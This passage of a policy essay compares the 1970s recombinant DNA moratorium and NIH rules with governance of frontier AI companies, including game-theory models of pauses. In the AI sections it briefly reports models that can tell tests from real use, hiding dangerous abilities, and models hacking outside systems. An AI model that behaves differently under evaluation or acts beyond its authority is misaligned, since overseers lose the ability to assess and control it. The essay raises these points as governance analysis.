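| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines keep prior review for certain experiments and remain mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. |

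The guidelines nearly became wholly voluntary. In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal from David Baltimore, an organizer of Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell. It would have turned the guidelines into a code of good practice, lowered most containment levels and abolished all penalties for breaking the rules. A working group chaired by Susan Gottesman rejected making the guidelines voluntary. Baltimore then offered a compromise, which the RAC amended. The amended version replaced the remaining bans with warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving bacteria new drug resistance. Gottesman proposed keeping the guidelines mandatory instead, and in February 1982 the RAC chose her proposal by 17 votes to 3.

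That vote suggests the scientists did not simply want to be free of rules. A Nobel laureate who had helped design the system proposed abolishing the penalties, and they rejected the proposal. But keeping the penalties burdened most laboratories fairly little, because they used K-12 and had been exempt since the previous July.

The dates only partly fit the evidence-based account. Falmouth came before NIH first relaxed the rules in December 1978, but the RAC had begun revising them five months before Falmouth. NIH did not publish a plan for systematic risk tests until April 1979. The polyoma results also date from that year, so those results could have informed the changes of January 1980 but not the first relaxation. The first relaxation therefore relied on expert judgment, a better understanding of genes and a few years without accidents.

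### What a clean record can prove

Talbot wrote that by 1983, researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg wrote that after 33 years and countless experiments, there had been no reported incident, and as far as anyone knew, none of the work had endangered public health.

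If something has *n* independent chances to cause harm and never does, we can be about 95% confident that the probability of harm each time is below 3/*n*. Three million clones without an accident would put the risk per clone below one in a million, at that confidence level.

The calculation assumes someone would have noticed the harm. Doctors would probably have noticed an outbreak of a new infection, but not a slight rise in a common cancer decades later. The calculation also assumes the clones were all alike. Most of them carried ordinary genes in weakened or laboratory bacteria, so their record is very weak evidence about the safety of the experiments NIH prohibited. Even a small probability of harm from each clone could matter if a single accident could start an epidemic.

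The lack of accidents during the 1970s could have meant either that the organisms were harmless or that the containment worked. The years after 1981 are more informative, because scientists did a vast amount of work with K-12 after NIH had dropped its special rules for it, and no epidemic followed. This is the best evidence that NIH was right to relax the rules, but it only became available afterward.

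None of this shows that the original caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The defenders' opinions wavered, however. Distillations recounts that when an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he replied that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

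### Who judged the evidence

Critics also objected that the scientists judging the risks had a personal stake in the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) cited unpublished NIH figures showing that, at the start of 1977, Harvard researchers held $528,627 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects and Stanford's biochemists held $1,439,676. The article concluded that nobody could expect these scientists to act primarily in the public interest, since restrictions threatened both their funding and their chances of recognition. It named Rowe as a member of the RAC, so he was advising on the rules while running the best-known test of whether they were necessary.

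Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, from the same year, argued that experts' estimates of risk and benefit depended partly on their philosophy, politics and material circumstances. It also said that molecular biologists, like everyone else, probably knew too little to guess at the wider ecological and evolutionary dangers.

The objection about interests applies less to Falmouth than to the RAC. The decisive opinions at Falmouth concerned infectious disease, and specialists in that field had less to gain from easier gene splicing. Those opinions also changed the minds of people who had been cautious. But the scientists who relied on them were also thinking about politics. Early in 1978 Berg was preparing a public letter saying that the earlier fears had been exaggerated and that new legislation was unnecessary. Nathans (1978), a fellow signer of the 1974 letter, agreed with the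 draft but suggested removing a reference to the public's anxiety.

Berg's letter to Schmitt also relies on much more than evidence about safety. He complained of endless local committee meetings and months of paperwork, and warned that leading American scientists were moving their work to foreign laboratories. He wrote that society had "more to fear from the intrusions of government" than from the research. These burdens were serious, but they would have been just as heavy if the risks had been real.

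Evidence helps explain which rules NIH relaxed first. Researchers had studied K-12 more thoroughly than any other organism, and NIH loosened restrictions on it the most, while some experiments still needed NIH's approval in 1982. K-12 was also the organism most scientists wanted to use. Impatience better explains why NIH did not wait for the test results before it first relaxed the rules.

### What the argument would require of AI

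Grace compared recombinant DNA with AI in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies risks from advanced AI. She noted that the guidelines had become less restrictive as new information emerged. She also thought recombinant DNA was probably a less novel danger than AI, since doctors already knew how to handle a new disease. Like the Asilomar rules, AI developers' safety frameworks match safeguards to estimated risk. If biotechnology is a guide, a company can accept strict rules early and expect the unnecessary ones to be dropped as evidence accumulates.

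Evidence can justify less oversight only if people can measure the danger. Laboratories could test the fear about E. coli K-12 by checking whether the bacterium survived in the gut, settled there, and passed on its genes. Researchers can test some AI risks too. For example, they can ask one group to plan a biological attack with a chatbot's help and another to plan one without it, then have experts compare the plans. RAND, a policy research organization, did this and reported in January 2024 that the chatbots of the time had made no statistically significant difference.

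But K-12 in 1982 was still the organism the experts had discussed in 1977. AI models change every few months, so a reassuring result soon goes out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model could give dangerous help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. The company had not established that the model could give such help.

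It is even harder to test whether an AI system would act against its developers' wishes, because an AI model, unlike a bacterium, may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. These findings do not prove that disaster is likely, and the size of the weapons risk remains uncertain. But they favor tightening the rules, because they cast doubt on the tests that would be needed to justify loosening them.

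The history of the NIH Guidelines offers only limited reassurance that rules can be tightened. The procedure adopted in 1978 allowed them to be tightened or loosened, but the changes for laboratory work almost all loosened them. The RAC did take on new duties when a new kind of risk appeared. In 1984 and 1985 its working group wrote standards for experiments that put recombinant genes into human patients, and the committee reviewed those experiments case by case.

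Much of the pressure to loosen AI rules has little to do with evidence that the risks are small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments and companies are giving up safety oversight to win a race, chiefly between the United States and China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China, but Congress did not enact it. Abiri writes as an advocate, and some of his predictions about AI weapons are more confident than the evidence allows, but he is right that a rival's progress does not show whether a technology is safe. Berg made a milder appeal to competition when he warned that scientists would leave for foreign laboratories, but he could also cite the agreement at Falmouth that K-12 was harmless.

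## The case that AI's industry-led start makes biotechnology a poor guide

Both earlier interpretations treat the history of genetic engineering as evidence about AI. Skeptics reply that companies, rather than publicly funded universities, lead AI development. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls this a key difference. If the pause held because of who employed the scientists and paid for their experiments, it is poor evidence about what companies would do.

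Other differences follow from that one. The table compares recombinant DNA around the time of the moratorium with frontier AI in late 2026.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who funded the work | Mostly NIH and other public bodies | Companies, their investors and their customers |
| Who employed the experts | Universities and public institutes | Companies, for most people with full access to the best models |
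| How many groups could do it | Few at first, but any good molecular biology laboratory could learn | A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| What it cost | An ordinary research grant | Hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model |
| Who could withhold money or publication | NIH could withhold grants, and scientists needed journals to get credit | Investors and customers can withhold money, but companies need not publish |
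| Whether anyone could physically contain the hazard | Yes, with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria | Partly, until someone releases or steals the model's files |
| Whether risk grew with capability | Only loosely | Yes, for several of the main risks |
| How far foreign rivalry mattered | Somewhat, mainly for jobs and prestige | A great deal |

### Who pays for the work and who can check it

NIH could make its grants depend on the guidelines, but no public agency has comparable leverage over a frontier AI developer. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

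The companies do not need the government's money either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

Early gene-splicing research cost far less than frontier AI development does. Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects at the start of 1977, or roughly $7 million in 2023 prices. Stanford's 2024 AI Index estimated that the computing for one 2023 Google model, Gemini Ultra, cost $191 million, about 26 times as much. Epoch AI, a research group, later put the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at about $490 million. These are outsiders' estimates, because companies rarely publish such costs. Companies have promised to spend far more. *Founder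 control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Few universities can compete at these prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%) and worked with universities on another five, while academia produced one on its own. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations, so the count does not cover every model released. It also leaves out university ideas that companies later use.

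By contrast, academic institutions produced about 85% of AI publications in 2023 and industry about 7%, according to the 2025 edition of the index. Many AI experts still work outside the companies, but most of them cannot build or fully examine the models that worry people.

Outsiders have a harder time checking safety claims about AI than they did in early biotechnology, partly because AI developers disclose less. A molecular biologist in 1974 could read a rival's paper and repeat the experiment. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin could test the fear about tumor viruses in a government laboratory without any company's permission. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, how much data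 they used or how long training took. A test comparable to Rowe and Martin's on an unreleased AI model requires its developer's help.

### What the founders own

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. A private sale of stock to partners such as Google and Nvidia brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

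*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders still holds shares worth about $20 billion. It values the company at around $1.1 trillion two days after the pricing, although the shares were trading slightly above $83. The two valuations probably count different sets of shares.

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, but the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion. A founder who hopes to do good with the other $16 billion also has a reason to want the share price to rise.

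OpenAI is still private. In late September it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). By early December the target valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes reported. Investors had not agreed to either figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thinks public shareholders could make such decisions harder, though private investors want returns too.

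Biotechnology's founders also became rich. Herbert Boyer put $500 into Genentech in 1976. The company raised $35 million when it went public in October 1980, and Boyer's holding was worth about $65 million by the end of the first day of trading. Adjusted for inflation, each Anthropic founder has roughly 75 times as much as Boyer had then.

The number of experts who own shares probably matters more. In 1980 most of the biologists who could judge the risks of recombinant DNA owned no part of Genentech. Anthropic's offering made thousands of its employees rich, including many of the people best placed to notice a danger in its models. Some AI company employees have called for a slowdown despite their stakes, but experts without a financial stake are much harder to find than they were in biotechnology in 1980.

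Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of its votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote them if they decided to slow down. But the founders do not seem to intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators regardless of what rivals do, but to adopt the rest of Dario Amodei's pacing proposals only if the whole industry does. In his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

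### RAND's comparison with four technologies

RAND has compared AI with genetic engineering in some detail. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also looked at nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. He asked how dangerous each technology was, whether it had military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it depended on physical things that someone could control. His answer depends on how AI develops:

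- If AI is dangerous and expensive, and needs physical equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is the better model, perhaps with an international agency.
- If it poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering may be the better model, with trusted institutions such as the National Academies helping researchers agree on rules.

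By these criteria, training a frontier model now looks more like nuclear technology than like gene splicing. But developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it. AI could therefore fit the first description when a company trains a model and the third description a few months later.

Vermeer lists private-sector leadership as a similarity between genetic engineering and AI, which contradicts the skeptics' claim. Private firms did not lead gene splicing in 1974, but Vermeer seems to group recombinant DNA with the editing of human embryos, a much later technique.

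In 2015 scientists tried Asilomar's approach again, calling for a halt to embryo edits that a person would pass on to their children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies anyway, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Vermeer explains that the group discussing recombinant DNA was small and argued mainly about technical safety. Embryo editing involved more people, more commercial interest and ethical questions that experiments could not settle. AI has all three complications. One scientist's breach does not show that commerce caused the norm to fail, but it does show that the Asilomar model was unreliable even within biology.

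Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed unless people first agree on the risks. He thinks geneticists broadly agreed in the 1970s and AI researchers do not now. The geneticists were less united than this suggests, given James Watson's opposition and the protests against the Berg letter. Still, most of them voted for the same statement, and it is hard to imagine AI researchers doing that today.

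His claim that recombinant DNA had no dual use, meaning no military application alongside the civilian ones, is less convincing. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus. American biologists did not feel that they were in an arms race, but the Soviet government was starting one at about the same time by setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program that went on to use genetic engineering. Western governments learned its scale only when defectors described it around 1990.

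### Which year of biotechnology AI resembles

Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, trains layered networks of simple mathematical units on large amounts of data. It did not start as an industry project. Much of the early work was academic, though some took place at Bell Labs, a company laboratory. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so it cost no more than early gene splicing did.

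Companies quickly took the lead in machine learning. The three researchers formed a company, and Google bought it in 2013. Stanford's 2023 AI Index found that academia released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, and that industry has led since then. Biotechnology moved at a similar speed. Boyer co-founded Genentech less than three years after his first paper with Stanley Cohen.

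The skeptics are therefore wrong about how AI began but right about when people became alarmed. Biologists raised their concerns in 1973, before anyone had founded a company to use the technique. AI was at the same stage around 2012, when its best-known achievement was labeling photographs and few people saw any reason to pause. The abilities that now cause concern came from much larger models, which only companies could afford to train. By the time AI had its own conference at Asilomar, in 2017, Google had owned the Toronto researchers' company for almost four years.

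The best match for AI today depends on what one compares:

- **Ownership:** AI has passed October 1980, when Genentech sold shares to the public.
- **Sales:** AI has passed October 1982, when the Food and Drug Administration approved insulin made in bacteria, the first drug from recombinant DNA. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.
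- **Federal oversight:** AI is closer to 1977 and 1978, when bills were failing in Congress and companies followed safety rules by choice.

No federal agency has the kind of power over AI models that the Food and Drug Administration had over the first products of genetic engineering. Genentech's insulin needed government approval before it could be sold in 1982, because existing drug law covered it regardless of who had paid for the research. An American AI developer does not need a federal license to release a general-purpose model, though companies do have legal duties under some states' AI laws and the European Union's AI Act.

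The most useful part of biotechnology's history for AI, rather than the moratorium, is therefore probably the period from about 1976 to 1986, and in particular the companies that took no NIH money. Like AI developers now, those companies faced safety rules that the government had no simple way to enforce.

### Differences that make the history less useful, and more worrying

The comparison breaks down most clearly on containment. A company can guard a model's files and let customers use it only over the internet, which was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025. This is a kind of containment, since the company can end access if something goes wrong. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and no one has found an equivalent of the weakened *E. coli*, a version that does useful work but reliably cannot survive outside containment.

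Progress and danger are also more closely linked in AI than they were in biotechnology. The hazard of a recombinant bacterium depended on which gene went into which host, and a cheap experiment could be as risky as an expensive one. Better technique often made the work safer, as with Genentech's synthetic insulin gene. AI developers seldom have that option, because the abilities that customers pay for can also be dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in a company's own software can also find them for an attacker.

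These two differences make the rules of 1976 a poor template, but the history is still not reassuring. If biologists found it hard to govern themselves with a physical hazard, public funding and mostly modest financial stakes, companies without those advantages should find it harder. On this view, the skeptics have shown only that biotechnology's successes do not transfer to AI, and its problems could be worse there.

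The inference that larger commercial stakes should make things worse assumes that such stakes were the main cause of biotechnology's problems. But the clearest breach of the guidelines came from a university laboratory, while Genentech changed its plans to comply. A chief executive can also order a whole laboratory to stop work, whereas Paul Berg could only ask other scientists to do so. And a handful of AI developers is easier to watch than the thousands of laboratories that were cloning genes by 1983. In 2025 OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

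Secrecy and foreign rivalry make the warning stronger whichever explanation is right. Self-governance requires someone to notice a breach. Rumors exposed the insulin breach at UCSF, where the scientists also had to publish to get credit. An AI company can keep both the experiment and the result secret. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings only after the hacking had started.

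The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, according to Quartz's summary of Stanford's 2026 figures. US private investment was far higher, at $285.9 billion compared with China's $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out a great deal of state money. The small gap between the models makes it easy to argue that any pause would hand China the advantage. Berg worried that scientists would move abroad, but he did not have to tell Congress that the country might lose its lead if it delayed by a few months.

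*Getting democracy wrong* (2024) argues that the Asilomar model is part of the problem. It finds that the principles from the 2017 AI conference set the agenda around the organizers' beliefs, restricted public involvement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. J. Benjamin Hurlbut made a similar complaint about the original 1975 meeting of biologists, which also kept most of the public out. The complaint has more force for AI because few of those biologists had a company to protect.

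### What could replace the grant

A government that wanted leverage like NIH's over AI companies would have to control something other than grants that they need.

Computing power is the most promising candidate. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Few other industries depend on so few suppliers. A control system might work like this:

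1. The law sets a threshold for the amount of computing in a training run.
2. A developer that plans to exceed it must notify a regulator and show that it has met certain safety conditions.
3. Chip sellers and data centers may not supply the computing until the regulator approves.

The United States has tried parts of this. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither policy made an American company's access to chips depend on the safety of its models. A rule that did would probably need an act of Congress, whereas NIH could attach conditions to its own grants without a new law.

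The threshold would also become outdated. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers did this largely by choosing better training data. Benchmarks don't measure danger, but if capable models keep getting smaller, more of them will fall below any fixed limit.

The history of encryption is another reason to focus on hardware. For two decades the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Vermeer reports that determined users got it anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weakened export versions left security flaws that lasted for years. He warns against relying on controls over things people can copy, such as software or model weights. Chips are much harder to copy, but controlling them does little to contain a model that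 someone has already released.

Government purchasing would be easier to use, since any buyer can set conditions. It worked for the early internet, when the US government was both the main funder and an essential first customer, but AI companies have many other customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum for one contract is about 0.6% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Government buyers also don't always want more caution. In early 2026 the department moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

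Public research money is still useful, mainly as a source of independent expertise. Since January 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot program that gives academics access to computing for AI research. The foundation can set rules for those academics but not for the companies. Funders may also decline to act as enforcers. In the 1970s National Security Agency officials tried and failed to get the foundation to stop funding cryptography research.

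Local governments have some leverage over AI developers because data centers need land, power and water. Together, AI data centers can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand. A town can delay a data center by refusing a permit, much as Cambridge held up research at Harvard in 1976. But the refusal does not make any model safer, and the company can build somewhere else.

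Anthropic's share offering created another way to hold the company to account, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about risks. The company warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the law is meant to protect investors, and a company can comply by describing a danger accurately while continuing to build the product.

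## Why the 1974 moratorium held, and when firms would keep one

From July 1974 to February 1975, biologists put off the experiments named in the Berg letter, even though the moratorium carried no penalties. NIH later used its grants to enforce safety rules. The biologists' reasons for complying matter for AI because competing companies may not share them.

### Whether everyone complied

Grace reports that everyone observed the moratorium. Her evidence is mostly later essays by Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who had organized much of the effort. The National Library of Medicine also calls the moratorium "universally observed", but that is Berg and Singer's phrase, so the library may be relying on their account. Berg and Singer would probably have heard about a breach, but they had reason to remember the episode as a success.

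Nobody had the job of checking laboratories, but an academic gained little from a secret experiment because credit came from publishing. A paper published soon after the halt would have made people wonder when the work was done. People wondered that about UCSF's insulin paper in 1977, but UCSF had also kept its breach of the NIH Guidelines quiet for a while. It is therefore safest to say only that no breach of the moratorium came to light.

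### Why it was easy to keep

The committee deliberately kept the list of deferred experiments narrow. In remarks that Grace quotes, David Baltimore explained that it chose two types of experiment whose deferral it expected people to accept without much thought. The case against splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria was vaguer, so the committee only advised caution there. This let biologists carry on with some of their most exciting work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that when the committee wrote its report, researchers had already joined fruit-fly DNA to plasmids and were ready to put it into bacteria. The frog experiment that caught the attention of Stanford's licensing office was also of the permitted kind. The halt did not cover patents either, and Stanford filed its application during the halt.

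The field's small size helped the moratorium hold. About 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries came to a 1972 workshop in Basel on the enzymes that cut DNA. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement would be much harder to reach in today's larger and more competitive field. Even in 1974, the advantage of being small was disappearing as splicing became easier. Berg recalled that a new cutting enzyme had made it so simple that it "could literally be a high school science experiment".

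The signers were eminent, and they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had as much to gain from continuing the research as anyone. Yi notes that the letter appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Fredrickson thinks the Academy's endorsement also helped, because without it a handful of Americans might have seemed to be shutting down a powerful new science on impulse. Baltimore had worried that such a small group could not bring about a moratorium.

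Almost everyone depended on NIH for funding. Baltimore told Grace that it provided "upward of 90%" of research money at the time. On the day Berg announced the committee's recommendations, NIH's director, Robert Stone, promised to act on them promptly. NIH also gave grants to some European laboratories, so it had influence abroad too. It never threatened to withdraw money from anyone who ignored the moratorium, but a scientist who did so would soon have needed another NIH grant.

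Scientists could also see when the halt might end, because by September 1974 the organizers had planned most of the Asilomar meeting. But James Watson recalled being depressed about Asilomar because he could not tell whether the delay would last six months or several years.

Scientists also feared that someone else would write the rules. According to EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, its former director John Tooze worried about regulations that would make research "all but impossible". Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) the lawyers had warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead, others who knew and cared less about the field would step in. The lawyers also explained that a technician could sue the head of a laboratory after an accident, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

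These warnings came in the last days of the moratorium, so they explain the vote for strict precautions better than why biologists complied for the seven months before it. A more important reason for their compliance seems to be that they had little to lose by waiting. They gave up a short list of experiments for a short time, and their main rivals gave up the same ones.

The years just before the moratorium support this, because scientists who held back alone did worse. Berg's group had already lost the credit for gene cloning by holding back. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. Watson listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over, and Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH eventually adopted the kind of conditions Lewis wanted.

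### What the delay cost

The evidence on how much the moratorium delayed research is mostly personal recollection. Watson said his own plans were delayed by a couple of years, when he "just thought about regulations, not about science". But the moratorium accounts for only seven months of that, and the guidelines for the rest.

Some scientists thought that delaying research would lead to deaths. At a meeting on tumor viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would slow the effort to control cancer. Even if five or ten people died for lack of them, he said, the lives saved by the research might justify those deaths. His argument is reasonable in principle, but it depends on the research soon leading to treatments. Bacterial insulin did not reach patients until 1982, and the moratorium had not stopped work on animal genes, so it would be hard to connect any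 patient's death to the seven-month pause.

Less obviously, the moratorium also made another one harder to start. Grace quotes a linguist, Paul Chapin, who said in the 1980s that many scientists were too embittered to take such an open position again. A National Science Foundation official reported that Singer had vowed not to touch another public policy issue for 100 years. The long political fight after Asilomar probably caused most of this bitterness, but scientists deciding whether to call for another halt would remember both the moratorium and the fight that followed.

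### Six cases, four of them from biology

In 2021 a summer fellow looked for other episodes like this one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* began with 20 leads and spent an hour or two on each. The author scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven scored well, and the author dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six were:

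- an effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939–1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany
- the Asilomar conference
- attempts by biology journals to restrict the publication of dangerous research
- self-governance by synthetic biologists
- screening of orders and customers by companies that make DNA
- self-governance in nanotechnology

The efforts by the physicists and at Asilomar were the most successful. The author concluded that such efforts are more likely when the danger is easy to see, the government looks ready to step in, the field is small, and both respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them. The efforts in nanotechnology, which lacked a visible danger, and synthetic biology, which lacked gatekeepers, both failed. The physicists succeeded without any threat of regulation, so not every condition is necessary.

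This evidence is thin because it covers only six cases, four of them from biology, and the author acknowledged that the scores were subjective. The study also looked only at groups that had tried to govern themselves. Learning what makes people try would also require cases in which they faced a similar danger and did nothing. Grace makes a similar point about her own work, which offers a single data point about actions she studied because they turned out to be important.

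Asilomar also seems to be the only one of the six in which people stopped doing the work itself. The physicists withheld papers but continued their experiments, and the DNA companies kept selling DNA.

The DNA companies are still the most useful comparison for AI because they were commercial rivals. Four of them controlled 80% of the market. Large drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA, pressed them to screen orders, and a supplier that refused risked losing important customers. The US government's later screening guidance was weaker than either of the industry's two standards.

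### The choice to pause or continue

A simple model helps show which of these conditions would matter for a company. Suppose several companies have agreed to pause, and one considers continuing in secret. Let *G* be what it gains by continuing, *p* the chance that the others find out, and *L* what it loses if they do. Continuing is worth *G* − *pL* on average compared with pausing, so a company that cares only about these gains and losses keeps the agreement if *pL* is larger than *G*.

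Take some invented numbers. The company gains 10 by continuing, others detect it with probability 0.8, and it then loses 20. The expected loss is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so continuing is worth 10 − 16 = −6, and pausing pays. Without the penalty, continuing is worth 10, and the company breaks the agreement. Smaller changes can have the same effect:

| Invented case | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Value of continuing |
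|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | −6 |
| No penalty | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | +10 |
| Detection half as likely | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | +2 |
| Gain twice as large | 20 | 0.8 | 20 | +4 |
| Penalty half as large | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | +2 |

Biologists in 1974 had little to gain by breaking the moratorium (a small *G*), because it covered few types of experiment and was short. If an experiment was worth doing, they were fairly likely to be caught (a fairly high *p*), since they had to publish it to get credit. A modest penalty (*L*), such as the disapproval of colleagues who would review their next grant application, could therefore have been enough to deter them.

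The model leaves out conscience, which mattered to some of the scientists. Janet Mertz, whose project started the controversy, said even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of danger was more than she wanted to be responsible for. She gave up the experiment even though she faced no penalty for continuing and didn't know whether others would do the same.

### When each would pause if the others did

The first example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a company does best by continuing while its rivals pause. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. If this is literally true, each company would be glad to pause if it could trust the others to pause too.

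Here is a second invented example, with two companies and no penalties. The numbers are what one company gets, including whatever value it places on safety:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 6 | −4 |
| **Company continues** | 4 | 2 |

The company prefers to pause if its rival pauses, since 6 is better than 4, and to continue if its rival continues, since 2 is better than −4. Pausing together and racing are both stable outcomes, so the same two companies might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

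If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4, and continuing is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 2. Pausing is better when *q* is above 0.75. A company that wants a pause, and believes its rival probably wants one too, will still race if it is only 70% sure the rival will pause.

A moratorium is harder to keep when there are more rivals. Suppose each rival independently keeps its word with probability 0.9, and a single company that continues spoils the pause for everyone. With two rivals, the chance that both pause is 0.81, which is enough. With three, it falls to 0.73, which is too low, so the pause fails even though every company is quite trustworthy.

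If continuing alone were worth 16 instead of 4, this example would become the same as the first one. The company would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, and trust would not help. That value depends partly on how dangerous the company thinks the work is. A company that expects to suffer from a disaster it might cause has less to gain by racing ahead. That may be why a visible danger seems to matter in the six cases, and why a pause is so hard to arrange when the companies disagree about the risk.

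### What would keep competing companies to a pause

On this model, frontier AI developers are less likely than the biologists were to keep a purely voluntary halt. They have more to gain by continuing, and they can profit from a better model without publishing how they made it, even if they use it only inside the company. But there are few developers at the frontier, which makes a halt easier to keep.

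A longer pause needs larger penalties, unless the companies would pause if others did. If a month's lead is worth 10, the penalty in the starting case is large enough to deter a company from breaking a one-month pause. Over two months the gain is 20, and even certain detection would only make the company indifferent between keeping the pause and breaking it. The same is true of a broader pause, because it stops more of the work that customers pay for. The Berg committee's short list would be a sensible model, though a list that leaves out everything profitable might also leave out the main dangers.

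Verification works differently in the two examples. When companies want to pause but don't trust each other, inspection may be enough by itself, because it raises *q*. When each company does better by cheating, inspection helps only if cheating has consequences. These need not be fines, since rivals who discover the breach could resume their own work, which would take away much of the cheater's gain. But resuming work ends the pause, so the threat deters only a company that values the pause.

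The penalty has to be larger than *G*/*p*, which in the starting case is 12.5. A regulator could lower this minimum by also taking away what the company gained, for instance by making it delete the model. A company that cheated would then keep its gain of 10 only if it escaped detection, which happens one time in five. Its expected gain before the penalty would be 2, and any penalty above 2.5 would deter it. This works only if the regulator acts before the company has used the model to win customers or build a better one.

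The threat of legislation is a weaker deterrent than it seems, because a new law would burden every company, including those that had paused, while the company that broke the agreement would keep everything it gained. The threat deters a company only if its own breach would make the law much more likely. This is plausible when there are three companies and the public is watching, but less so when there are thirty.

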